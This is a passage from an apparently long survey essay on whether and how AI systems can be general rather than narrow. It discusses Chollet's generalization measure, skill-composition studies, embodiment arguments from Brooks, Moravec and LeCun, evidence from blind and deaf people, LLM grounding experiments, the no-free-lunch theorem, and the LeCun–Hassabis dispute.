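The fast learner absorbs everything in the first round, so its experience is 10 × 0.06 = 0.6. The other 90 lessons add nothing, because they contain nothing new to it. The slow learner retains a tenth of each lesson per round. Each lesson is worth 0.06 to it in the first round, 0.054 in the second, and so on down to 0.006 in the tenth, for a total of 0.33 per lesson and 3.3 for all ten.

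| System | Lessons needed | P | E | GD | GD / (P + E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.63 |
| Slow learner | 100 | 0.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| Program with the solution built in | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test of final skill would give all three systems the same score. By Chollet's measure, the fast learner is more than four times as intelligent as the slow one, if θ and ω are the same for both. The third system scores zero because its engineers left nothing for it to generalize.

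Nobody can compute this score for a real system, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for a job, and Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge would usually be impractical. He recommends comparing only systems with similar priors and measuring how much experience each needs to reach a fixed level of skill. This is hard with a chatbot, because it has learned from so much text that its developers may not know how much of a given solution it already contains. The formula is more useful for finding what a benchmark leaves out than for ranking models.

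### The first-step fallacy

An older objection is that people wrongly treat each narrow success as progress towards general AI. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) lists this as the first of four fallacies in AI research. People greeted Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson in similar terms, and people said much the same of OpenAI's language model GPT-3.

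The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, borrowing a term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, called this the "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is to claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI", so that even a trivial improvement counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Measurements of the monkey's height would look encouraging, but it could climb no higher than the top of the tree.

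Dreyfus and Mitchell see common sense as the obstacle to making narrow systems general. For Mitchell, this includes basic knowledge of space, time, causes and other people, as well as the ability to form abstractions and draw analogies. The expert systems of the 1980s applied rules written down by specialists. They failed in unfamiliar situations because the specialists also relied on knowledge they didn't know they had, which the rules left out. Neural networks learn from data instead of rules, but Mitchell points out that they often learn shortcuts, associations that give the right answer for the wrong reason. She adds that people count being able to use something in a new context as part of having learned it, whereas machine-learning researchers study this in a separate field, transfer learning, and haven't yet solved it.

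The argument shows that a first success doesn't prove there is a path to the goal, but it doesn't rule one out. We know that climbing a tree can't reach the moon because trees stop growing, but nobody has an equally good reason to think that larger networks and more data must stop short of general intelligence. Mitchell herself said it was debated whether those would be enough or something more fundamental was missing. The record since then is mixed. In 2021 she listed conversational companions, self-driving cars and housekeeping robots as technologies that had turned out much harder than many people expected. ChatGPT appeared the following year, built on a successor to GPT-3, so at least one of her supposed first steps led to a further advance.

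### Too many combinations to train one by one

Most useful tasks combine several skills, and the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of skills. Suppose a household robot has 20 skills, such as opening a drawer, reading a label and pouring, and each job uses five of them in a row. There are 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences. At 100 demonstrations per sequence, its makers would need 320 million. One more skill would add almost 900,000 sequences. Many sequences make no sense, such as those where the robot pours from a jug before picking it up, but the number of sensible ones also grows quickly.

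A person who can do each of the 20 things doesn't need to practise every sequence of them. So a machine that does people's jobs must be able to combine skills in ways nobody has trained it to, and that ability can't be another item on the list.

Early evidence suggested that neural networks were bad at this. *Memorize or generalize?* (2018) cites a 2017 experiment in which recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, failed at a simple navigation task when the test required combining skills systematically. The paper also discusses the usual workaround, a set of specialist modules with a controller to choose between them. These designs often needed people to specify when to use each module, or to program part of what each module did, so it was hard to see how they could handle an open-ended supply of new skills.

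Later models do better. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), researchers further trained a language model with 13 billion parameters on texts that combined up to three language skills. The model got better at combining four and even five skills. It also improved just as fast with skills from categories left out of the training examples.

*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) finds something similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The researchers used reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers, then tested the models on longer ones. Given 32 attempts at each puzzle, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved nearly 70 per cent of those with five numbers and around 40 per cent of those with six. The models also handled a family of arithmetical patterns that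 the researchers had removed from training, such as dividing one number by another and adding a third. The success rates would be lower with a single attempt, but the models did perform substantially better than before this training.

These results weaken the argument from numbers. A system trained on short combinations can handle some longer ones, so its developers don't have to train it on millions of sequences separately. But the new combinations closely resembled the old ones. The 2024 paper says this about its language skills, and Countdown puzzles of any length use the same four arithmetical operations. A household job that combines reading, pouring and calming a frightened child may be harder. The argument from numbers still shows that generality takes more than a list of skills, but ordinary training seems able to supply at least part of what else is needed.

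### Who does the adapting

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) offers a more recent version of the view. It defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person has to change the system from outside whenever a change in the setting calls for different behaviour. A general system would change itself. This definition doesn't depend on how many tasks a system can do, so a very capable system can be very narrow.

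Kriuk judges foundation models to be mostly narrow by this test. These are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many uses, but someone still has to write the prompt, choose what to train the model on next, and decide which documents it should look up. Kriuk accepts that scale has produced impressive coverage, but thinks it yields only "broader narrow intelligence". Kriuk's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, which stays the same kind of network even when a simple decision tree would suit the problem better. However, a model that can write and run code can write a decision tree, which weakens the example.

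Kriuk proposes an index of adaptivity,

α = (1 − h / h_max) · ρ,

where h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, h_max is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and ρ is the system's performance as a fraction of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and a new system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The index is at least something one can try to count, though the count depends on what qualifies as a setting. The monograph is theoretical and has no experiments.

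The verdict on foundation models depends heavily on treating a prompt as an outside adjustment. A manager who explains a new job to an employee is also acting from outside, but we don't conclude from this that the employee is narrow. The test should be how much the explanation leaves for the listener to work out. Elsewhere in the monograph, Kriuk counts learning from examples in a prompt as one way a system can reconfigure itself. If that is right, the same exchange can count both as a person adapting a model and as a model adapting itself, and the definition gives no way to decide how much of the adaptation to attribute to each.

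Goertzel (2023), in *Generative AI vs. AGI*, reached a similar conclusion about the language models of mid-2023. He called them "closed-scope" systems because they could do a broader range of tasks than any one person, but only tasks that people had already demonstrated on the internet. Humans, by contrast, now do many things that nobody knew how to do 100 years ago. This is a high standard, because it compares one model with all of humanity over a century, and most individuals never invent a new kind of task. Goertzel thinks building systems with broad scope and strong generalization is qualitatively different from building narrower ones. He calls this the "core AGI hypothesis" and says researchers are far from agreeing on it.

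### A different meaning of "depth"

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, argue that breadth without depth is an "illusion of prosperity". They say a system has depth if it can generate new concepts, reconcile them when they conflict and give reasons, and keep a continuous identity over time. This is different from performance, so their criticism is not the common complaint that chatbots do many things badly. By their definition, Deep Blue has no depth, even though it was very good at chess.

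Wang and Ji illustrate the first condition with a child who thinks that pouring water into a taller glass makes more of it. To correct the mistake, the child has to form a new concept, that the quantity stays the same when the shape changes. More observations of water are not enough by themselves. For the third condition, they describe a student who says one day that the Earth is round and the next that it is flat, and can't explain the change. They hold that language models contradict themselves in the same way and only recombine patterns in their data. They expect real breadth to grow out of depth, so adding tasks to a system that lacks depth would not help.

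The most useful part of the proposal is forming a new concept, which is close to what Chollet means by handling an unfamiliar task. Requiring a continuous identity for intelligence is harder to defend. A person with severe amnesia may be unable to explain why they have changed their mind since yesterday, yet can still reason well about a new problem. Consistency over time may matter a great deal for trusting a system or holding it responsible, but those questions are separate from whether it is general.

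### Whether learning ability is itself a matter of degree

The main difficulty with the view that narrow and general systems differ in kind is that learning ability also comes in degrees. Chollet writes that general intelligence "is not a binary property", Kriuk allows that some systems are narrower than others, and Goertzel expects real systems to have varying amounts of limited generality. Narrow and general systems might therefore be at opposite ends of a single scale that measures learning ability rather than the number of tasks a system can do.

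Extending the breadth formula shows this. Let B(p, n) be the share of tasks unfamiliar to both the system and its developers on which the system reaches level p after n examples. For Stockfish, B is zero for any n, because it can't learn any task other than chess. For AlphaZero's learning method, B might be respectable for board games if n is in the millions. For people, it is fairly high even when n is small. The only sharp break is between systems that can learn a new task and systems that can't.

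A large enough difference in degree can have the practical effect of a difference in kind. A machine that needs a million attempts to learn a task and one that needs three differ only in the number of attempts, but only the second could cook dinner tonight in a stranger's kitchen. The slower learner may catch up where a computer can easily generate experience, as it can with board games, but it won't where each attempt takes time or breaks something.

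The surviving part of the case for a difference in kind is Chollet's claim that the power to generalize is independent of built-in knowledge and training data, so adding either can raise skill without changing that power. This is true of his lookup table by construction. For large neural networks it is an empirical claim, and some evidence counts against it. Larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to learn a new way of stacking blocks, and practice at combining two or three language skills helped with combinations of five. Even Kriuk grants that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt seems to have emerged as a by-product of making language models bigger.

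Familiarity could also explain each of these findings. Fewer tasks are unfamiliar to a network trained on more kinds of task, so it will seem to learn faster even if its way of learning hasn't improved. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to compare how many examples broadly and narrowly trained networks require to learn tasks that are equally unfamiliar to both. Such tasks are hard to find for a model trained on much of the public internet.

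## The view that intelligence must grow from sensing and acting

A model trained on the public internet learns about the world from what people have written about it. Some researchers, many of them roboticists or neuroscientists, think this is the wrong place to start. In their view, human language and reasoning depend on a much older ability to perceive and move, and a machine without that ability will have gaps that text can't fill. Alan Turing considered the idea at the end of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. He thought researchers should try two approaches, one starting with an abstract activity such as chess, and the other giving a machine "the best sense organs that money can buy" and teaching it as one teaches a child.

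People who hold this view usually claim that rich sensing and acting are necessary for general intelligence. The claim that extra cameras and arms would make a narrow system general is much stronger, because it assumes they are also sufficient, and it needs different evidence.

### Brooks's robots

Rodney Brooks built mobile robots at MIT in the 1980s, when most AI programs manipulated symbols. A typical program started from a description of a scene, such as bananas hanging above a box, and reasoned about how a monkey could reach them. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990), he objects that no single description suits every purpose. To tell whether the bananas are rotten, the monkey would need different information, but a person had usually decided in advance what the description included.

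Brooks proposed the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system has to get all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action. Such a system needs few stored descriptions because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and contains every detail, so the system only has to sense the right parts of it often enough. Typed input and output are not grounded by this standard, so a chatbot would not qualify.

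His first robot, Allen, had sonar sensors and three layers of control, each of which led from sensing to movement.

1. The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. Every sonar echo acted as a push away from the object, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If object i was at distance d_i in direction u_i, the total push was F = −Σ u_i / d_i², and the robot moved that way if F was large enough. A separate reflex stopped it when something was right in front.
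2. The second layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the push from obstacles, so that Allen wandered around without collisions.
3. The third layer looked for distant places and steered towards them. Since the lower layers might make the robot swerve, it kept track of where Allen had really gone and corrected the heading.

Allen seemed to an observer to have purposes, an appearance Brooks attributed to the interaction of simpler behaviours. A later robot, Toto, could make maps. Whenever it recognised a new landmark, an unused piece of its program began to represent that place and formed links with the pieces for neighbouring places. To find a route, Toto spread a signal outwards from the goal along these links.

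When Brooks gave talks about his robots, people often told him that his approach would never scale up to some harder task. He replied that nobody complains when a medical program can't climb a mountain, and that it is unfair to dismiss an elephant's intelligence because it doesn't play chess. This is a good defence of studying narrow systems, but it doesn't explain how they become general. Brooks admitted that this was an open question for both camps. His robots did simple things reliably in messy worlds, and he could only hope that his methods would extend to harder tasks. Symbolic programs reasoned cleverly about very simple worlds, and their designers could only hope that their methods would extend to messy ones. Brooks still had to work out, among other problems, how to get more than about a dozen behaviours to work together.

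Neither hope has worked out as expected. The programs that now write essays and software learned mostly from text, which Brooks had ruled out, but they are also very unlike the hand-written symbol systems he was attacking. Brooks has not given up the argument. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that he recently republished his 2011 paper "The Case for Embodied Intelligence".

### Why a toddler's skills are harder than chess

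Brooks argued for starting with bodies mainly because evolution took so long to produce them. By his rough dates, single cells appeared 3.5 billion years ago, fish 550 million years ago, people in something like their present form 2.5 million years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago. More than 99.9 per cent of that time had passed before people appeared. Brooks concluded that language, reason and expert knowledge must be fairly simple to add once an animal can move and sense well enough to stay alive.

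Hans Moravec, another robotics researcher, made a related observation, now called Moravec's paradox. It is comparatively easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move. Moravec argued that natural selection has worked on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both without effort and don't notice how difficult they are. Arithmetic is recent, and people are very bad at it. William Shanks spent years calculating pi by hand and reached 707 decimal places in 1873, but his digits were wrong after the 527th. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. Moravec estimated that the neurons people use for seeing and moving could do about a trillion calculations a second if they were rewired as arithmetic circuits.

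Moravec also thought that moving around leads to intelligence. In *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), he points out that nearly all natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers want are large mobile animals. *Robots That Rove*, an essay he wrote a few years later, compares animals' nervous systems. Stationary animals have about a hundred neurons, slugs and worms a thousand, and the smartest insects a million, while animals whose behaviour is close to ours have about a hundred billion. Moravec therefore expected roving vehicles to lead directly to machines that equal people.

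The comparison suggests that an animal that doesn't move has little use for a big brain. It is much weaker evidence that movement produces general intelligence, since tuna and cattle have long moved around without developing it. How long an ability took to evolve is also a doubtful measure of its difficulty. Abstract reasoning may have appeared late because few animals had a use for it.

Moravec's paradox can be used to argue against Brooks. If reasoning is the easy part, engineers may be able to build it first and leave perception for later. Brooks anticipated a version of this objection, that symbols were evolution's key invention and researchers could start from there. He answered that robots controlled by symbolic programs did worse than his own. This was fair evidence about how to build a robot in 1990, but it doesn't show that a machine must be able to perceive and move before it can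 reason.

### Artificial animals, video and experience

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues revived the evolutionary argument in 2023, in *Catalyzing next-generation artificial intelligence through NeuroAI*. They propose an "embodied Turing test", which compares an artificial animal with the living one. An artificial beaver would have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel would have to jump through trees. Because games and language are unusually well developed in people, or unique to them, Zador and colleagues focus instead on what all animals have inherited from 500 million years of evolution. They expect this shared foundation to provide the flexibility that AI systems lack. Passing one of these tests would be a considerable achievement, but a machine that could do only what a beaver does would still be narrow. The proposal therefore assumes that little further work would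 be needed to get from animal abilities to general intelligence.

Yann LeCun, a co-author of that article and Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, puts more weight on perception than on movement. In talks he has compared the data that reaches a child with the data that goes into a language model. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 million bytes a second, which gives

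16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes.

By the age of four, a child has received about as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from its training text. That text contains 3 × 10¹³ tokens of about three bytes each, or 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes, and would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read.

LeCun concludes that machines should learn a "world model" from video, meaning an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what a given action would change. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, advises against predicting every pixel, because much of what a camera records is unpredictable, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind. Instead, an encoder E turns each scene into an abstract summary, and a predictor P works on the summaries. If x is the present scene, a an action and y the scene that follows, training reduces

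distance( P(E(x), a), E(y) ).

An encoder that gave every scene the same summary would bring this to zero without learning anything, so the training method has to prevent that. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a 2025 model of this type, learned from more than a million hours of internet video and then needed under 62 hours of robot recordings to plan simple pick-and-place movements. A robot can evidently learn some of what it needs from video before it moves.

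Counting bytes is a crude way to compare the two, though. One moment of vision is nearly identical to the next, so most of the child's data is repetition. LeCun thinks repetition helps, because a learner has to find regularities. But blind children aren't far behind sighted children, as we would expect them to be if the flow of visual data were what made children intelligent.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who wrote *Reward is enough* with two others, put more emphasis on acting. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that progress from human data is slowing, and that agents should learn mostly from long streams of their own actions and the results. For example, a health assistant's reward might depend on a user's resting heart rate instead of on whether somebody liked its advice. Silver and Sutton worry that a system trained only on human reasoning inherits human mistakes.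 A system trained on the beliefs of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and could have discovered the error only by testing its ideas on the world.

One of Silver and Sutton's examples is DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated a hundred million more by trial and error. Its only environment is a program that checks proofs. Silver and Sutton therefore require action and accurate feedback, but an agent could get both through software. Brooks, by contrast, would have counted AlphaProof as ungrounded. Citing all these researchers as supporters of "embodiment" combines at least three different requirements: a moving body, a view of the physical world, and consequences to learn from.

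### Why some definitions leave the body out

Opponents of this view regard sensors and actuators as equipment the mind uses. A physicist who becomes paralysed can no longer make tea, but nobody would call this a loss of intelligence. Morris and colleagues followed the same intuition when they made physical tasks optional in the Levels of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It leaves out motor skill and touch to measure the mind "rather than the quality of its actuators or sensors". Gary Marcus, a co-author, had earlier proposed cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen as a test of AGI.

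"A Definition of AGI" doesn't apply the principle consistently. Seeing and hearing are two of its ten components of intelligence, and the component for speed includes how quickly and accurately a system moves a mouse pointer. A well-educated adult who was born blind would lose marks for being unable to see. Vision may belong on the list because many ordinary tasks involve pictures, but many also involve hands, so the same reason would justify including manual skill.

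Burnell and colleagues include motor control, whether of a body or of robotic actuators, under the faculty of generating outputs. They assign the choice of what to do to reasoning and planning, and say the two can be at least partly separated. So a system that devised an excellent plan for clearing a table and then knocked over the glasses would be weak only in execution. This seems better than leaving the body out, since it counts clumsiness as a weakness without treating it as poor reasoning.

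None of these definitions refutes Brooks's claim, however, because it is about how intelligence develops. A history exam doesn't test eyesight, for example, but most candidates learned their history by reading.

### What people can learn without a sense

People who lack a sense from birth provide the closest thing to an experiment on whether intelligence needs rich sensing. In *Language and Experience* (1985), Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman describe Kelli, a blind child who used the word "look" sensibly by the age of three. Told to look up, she raised her hands and kept her head still, while sighted children in blindfolds tilted their faces upwards. Kelli had worked out that looking is a way of finding out about things, and used the word for how she did this herself, with her hands.

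In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked 20 adults born blind to order animals by size and sort them by shape, skin texture and colour. The blind adults largely agreed with sighted ones about everything except colour. If blind people learned appearances by remembering descriptions, they should have done well on colour, because sighted people found it the easiest feature to describe. The pattern of disagreements suggested that they inferred an animal's appearance from its kind and habitat, as someone who knows that a bat is a mammal can work out that it has fur.

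Deaf children provide even clearer evidence that a missing sense need not itself delay mental development. Brenda Schick and colleagues (2007), in *Language and Theory of Mind*, tested whether 176 deaf children understood that other people can have false beliefs. Deaf children of deaf parents, who generally have sign language from the start, did as well as hearing children of the same age. Those with hearing parents, who often get full access to a language late, were significantly behind. Both groups were deaf, so the likely cause of the delay is the shortage of language. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch, and later earned a university degree.

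Moving one's own limbs seems less essential to understanding what others do with theirs than one might suppose. In *Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (2016), Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza found that people born without arms, or with very short ones, recognised arm and hand actions as quickly and accurately as other people.

An animal experiment provides better support for Brooks. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. In each pair, one kitten walked and its movements pulled the other along in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to judge depth and to put out its paws before it reached a surface. The passenger did not, so seeing without acting was not enough to learn these skills. The passengers recovered within days once they could run about freely, which suggests that the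 missing experience can come later.

Held also worked on a 2011 study of five children in India who had been blind from birth and gained sight through surgery between the ages of 8 and 17. In the first two days after surgery, they did little better than chance when they tried to pick out by sight an object they had just felt. The children the researchers retested had improved greatly within about a week. This is evidence against the view that it is too late to add a sense to a mind that has developed without it, although some aspects of such children's vision remain poor for life.

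So no particular sense is necessary for general intelligence, and neither are working arms. But the evidence can't establish that a mind could do without every sense and every means of action, because everyone in these studies could feel, move some part of the body and affect other people. They had also inherited brains that evolved in animals with working eyes, ears and limbs, and a newly created neural network has no such inheritance.

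### Animals with better senses than ours

Rich sensing isn't enough to make an animal highly intelligent. Mantis shrimps have twelve types of colour receptor and people have three, but Hanne Thoen and colleagues found in 2014 that the shrimps are worse than people at telling similar colours apart. Apparently they recognise colours quickly by which receptor responds, without the fine comparisons that human brains make. Other animals with rich senses are impressive within their own ways of life: dogs smell far more than we do, bats navigate by echoes, and an octopus has eight flexible arms covered in suckers that can taste.

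The brains of these species differ so much that comparing them tells us little about what a new sense would do for a given learner. Chimpanzees and humans are a closer comparison because their eyes, ears and hands are fairly similar. In the early 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months and treated the two alike. Gua was ahead at first in strength and several practical skills, but she never learned to speak. A chimpanzee's throat is badly suited to speech, so this is not a pure test of intelligence. Still, nearly equal senses, means of action and experience clearly did not lead to equal abilities, so how much a learner gets from its senses depends on the learner.

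### What models learn about the perceived world from text

A text-only language model is an even more extreme case than a person without sight or hearing, since it has no ordinary senses. *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, a 2023 paper, sets out how to use such models as evidence. If their concepts don't differ measurably from those of a system with senses, there is little reason to say that grounding matters for the tasks in question.

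Colour was an early test. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared several text-trained models' internal representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours matches how different they look to people. The two arrangements corresponded to a significant degree, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. A year later Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave language models a few colour names along with the numerical codes that screens use for them, and the largest model could extend the scheme to other colours. Web pages contain many such codes, so the model did not arrive at its answers by inference alone. Still, text evidently contains a good deal of information about how colours are related.

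Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested a much wider range of concepts. They used about 4,442 English words that people had already rated in two surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the ratings are not about a particular sense or movement, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six are about senses, such as how far one experiences the thing by smell, and five are about actions with parts of the body, such as the hand or the torso. Xu and colleagues gave four language models the same instructions as the human raters and ran each model four times.

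They then tested whether a model's ratings resembled one person's as closely as another person's did. The table counts the ratings on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than a person.

| Model | Trained on | General ratings (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Actions (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | text | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | text | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | text, images and video | 3 | 0 | 0 |
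| GPT-4 | text and images | 7 | 4 | 2 |

Differences between concrete and abstract words didn't explain the pattern. The models' agreement with people hardly changed when Xu and colleagues controlled for concreteness.

GPT-4's results seem to show that adding a sense helped. In the study's 2023 preprint, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, the models' ratings of how strongly people experience something by sight correlated with human ratings at 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. In the published version, the more closely a rating was tied to vision, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement. Ratings for touch also improved, although GPT-4 had no sense of touch.

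The comparison between Gemini and PaLM gives weaker evidence. The link with vision accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation, and Gemini did not match people on any of the senses, even though it had learned from videos as well as pictures. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many undisclosed ways besides its training on images. Some of GPT-4's advantage probably comes from vision, but the study can't show how much.

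Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the especially poor results on actions. People may seldom write down what their bodies do, or knowledge of actions may depend more on having a body. Better text could fix the first problem, so only the second explanation supports Brooks. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) favours something like the first. It argues that a model relies on the grounding that human writers have already put into their words, and so succeeds where its training text on a subject is plentiful, accurate and consistent. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a more recent experiment in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings of sensory and motor strength. This suggests that the problem was partly a lack of suitable data, although practice at the rating task itself might produce the same improvement.

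Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 newer models on abstract words such as "justice". They gave each model 293 words and asked for four properties or situations that each word brought to mind, as psychologists had previously asked people. They sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, feelings and inner states, social life, and verbal association. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer feelings. Across words, the best model's pattern of answers had a correlation of only 0.37 with the human pattern, compared with an expected correlation of about 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

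The gap nearly closed when Chlapanis and colleagues named the categories. They asked the models to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales such as colour, touch and emotion. The best correlation with human ratings was 0.76, compared with about 0.89 between people, and larger models did better on this task. The models evidently have much of the relevant knowledge and use it when a question requires it, but don't bring it up unprompted as people do. This may hardly matter for a system that answers questions, but it could matter more for one that must notice, without being asked, that a pan handle is hot.

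The 0.97 probably makes the difference look larger than it is, because it compares averages over groups of people, while ten runs of a single model may be more like one person answering ten times. Still, the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. They included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which all accept images as well as text, so if missing senses explain the gap, image input alone has not closed it.

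## The view that no intelligence is general

On all three views so far, people are the example of a general intelligence. A fourth view is that people are specialists too, with an unusually large and useful set of skills, and that "human-level generality" is just a name for that set. If so, we can ask which further tasks cameras and arms would let a narrow system do, and how well, but it makes little sense to ask whether they would make it general.

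### Tasks that no person can learn

*Human ≠ AGI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) uses a strict definition, under which an agent is general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. By this definition, people aren't general if some machine can learn even one task that no person can. Yampolskiy lists several such tasks that narrow AI systems could already do in 2020, including extracting a password from the sound of typing and predicting from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes.

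He also quotes Chollet's example of finding routes through a set of points on a map. People are fairly good at finding a short route, but when asked for the longest one, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest unvisited point. The longest-route problem is no harder to state, but people are badly suited to it.

In a thought experiment that Yampolskiy also quotes, LeCun imagines a surgeon cutting the nerve fibres that leave an infant's eyes, about a million from each, and reconnecting them in a random but fixed order. The brain would still receive all the information, but LeCun is sure that it would never learn to see as well, because the visual cortex is wired for neighbouring fibres to carry neighbouring parts of the scene. The shuffle would not affect an artificial network that linked every input to every unit in its next layer, because nothing in its design depends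 on which inputs are neighbours. For the same reason, it would need more examples to learn from ordinary pictures. The value of a new sensor therefore depends partly on whether its data arrive in a form that suits the learner.

Yampolskiy's conclusion follows from his definition, but the definition is very demanding. It makes AGI the same as superintelligence, as he says himself. To compare a dog, a chatbot and a person, he has to use a weaker term, "limited domain generality". He also restricts his claim about impossible tasks to people without computers. People built the systems that predict smoking from retinas, so whether people "can" do this task depends on whether their tools count as part of them.

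### Whether intelligence belongs to the agent alone

In *Extended Intelligence*, Barack and Jaegle (2022) define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks. They argue that it belongs to an agent together with its context, which can include its surroundings, other agents, language and technology. They compare this to a circuit made of a battery, a wire and a socket, where only all three together are disposed to light a bulb. Since an agent's performance generally changes when its context does, they conclude that we shouldn't credit the agent alone with intelligence. They also conclude that intelligence is specific to tasks and that no single scale can rank all agents.

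On this account, a robot with a new hand is a different intelligent system, and nobody can say how capable a chatbot is without specifying its harness and tools. That is a sensible way to read test results, but contexts can change a lot or a little, and some agents cope with the change much better than others. A doctor who moves abroad keeps most of her skill, while AlphaGo would have none at draughts. This difference is much of what people mean when they call the doctor more general, and researchers can measure it by keeping the agent the same and varying the context.

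### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Writers who deny that intelligence can be general often cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, if f ranges over every possible problem and all problems count equally, then

Σ_f performance(A, f) = Σ_f performance(B, f)

for any two algorithms A and B.

For example, suppose someone writes down three digits, each 0 or 1, shows you the first two and asks for the third. There are eight possible sequences. The rule "repeat the second digit" is right for 000, 011, 100 and 111, which is half of them. Every other rule is also right for half, because each visible pair is followed by 0 in one sequence and by 1 in another. But if the digits record whether it rained on three successive days, "repeat" will be right more than half the time, because rainy days tend to come together.

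The theorem implies that a learner has to make assumptions about the problems it will meet, but it doesn't rule out a learner that is good at a very wide range of real problems. Chollet points out that the theorem weights all conceivable problems equally, while the problems that arise in our universe are far from an even sample of them. With only ten yes-or-no inputs, there are 1,024 possible cases and 2^1,024 (about 10^308) possible rules for answering yes or no. Nearly all of these rules are arbitrary lists of answers, in which half the list gives no information about the rest. No agent can learn such a rule from examples, and there is rarely any reason to. Yampolskiy cites work by Max Tegmark and others that attributes the success of neural networks partly to the laws of physics, which favour simple patterns that such networks fit well.

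The theorem does not favour specialists either. AlphaFold does no better than random guessing when its performance is averaged over every possible problem. Yampolskiy suggests that the theorem would not apply to an AI able to choose among many algorithms, but a procedure for choosing an algorithm is itself an algorithm, so the theorem still applies.

### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute became public in December 2025. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun told a podcast there was "no such thing as general intelligence". He said the phrase is meant to refer to human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised and our sense of being general is an illusion. He gave the example of chess, which people play badly compared with machines because people can't hold enough possible continuations in memory.

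Demis Hassabis, who co-founded and runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kind of data it learns from. But he argued that a general system's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and today's large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. On chess, he found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented the game at all.

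Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, continue the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say that even if brains were, finite memory, time and attention would limit people to a tiny fraction of possible problems. People don't notice the rest because they can't perceive their own blind spots. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer very difficult.

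Each side uses an argument that proves too much. A cheap laptop is about as close to a Turing machine as a brain is, but nobody calls it intelligent for that reason. Being able to run any program is different from being able to find the right one from a realistic amount of experience. LeCun's point about being limited to a tiny part of the space of problems applies to every finite system, so it can't explain why people seem so much more general than AlphaGo. Most of the remaining space also consists of patternless rules like those in the yes-or-no example.

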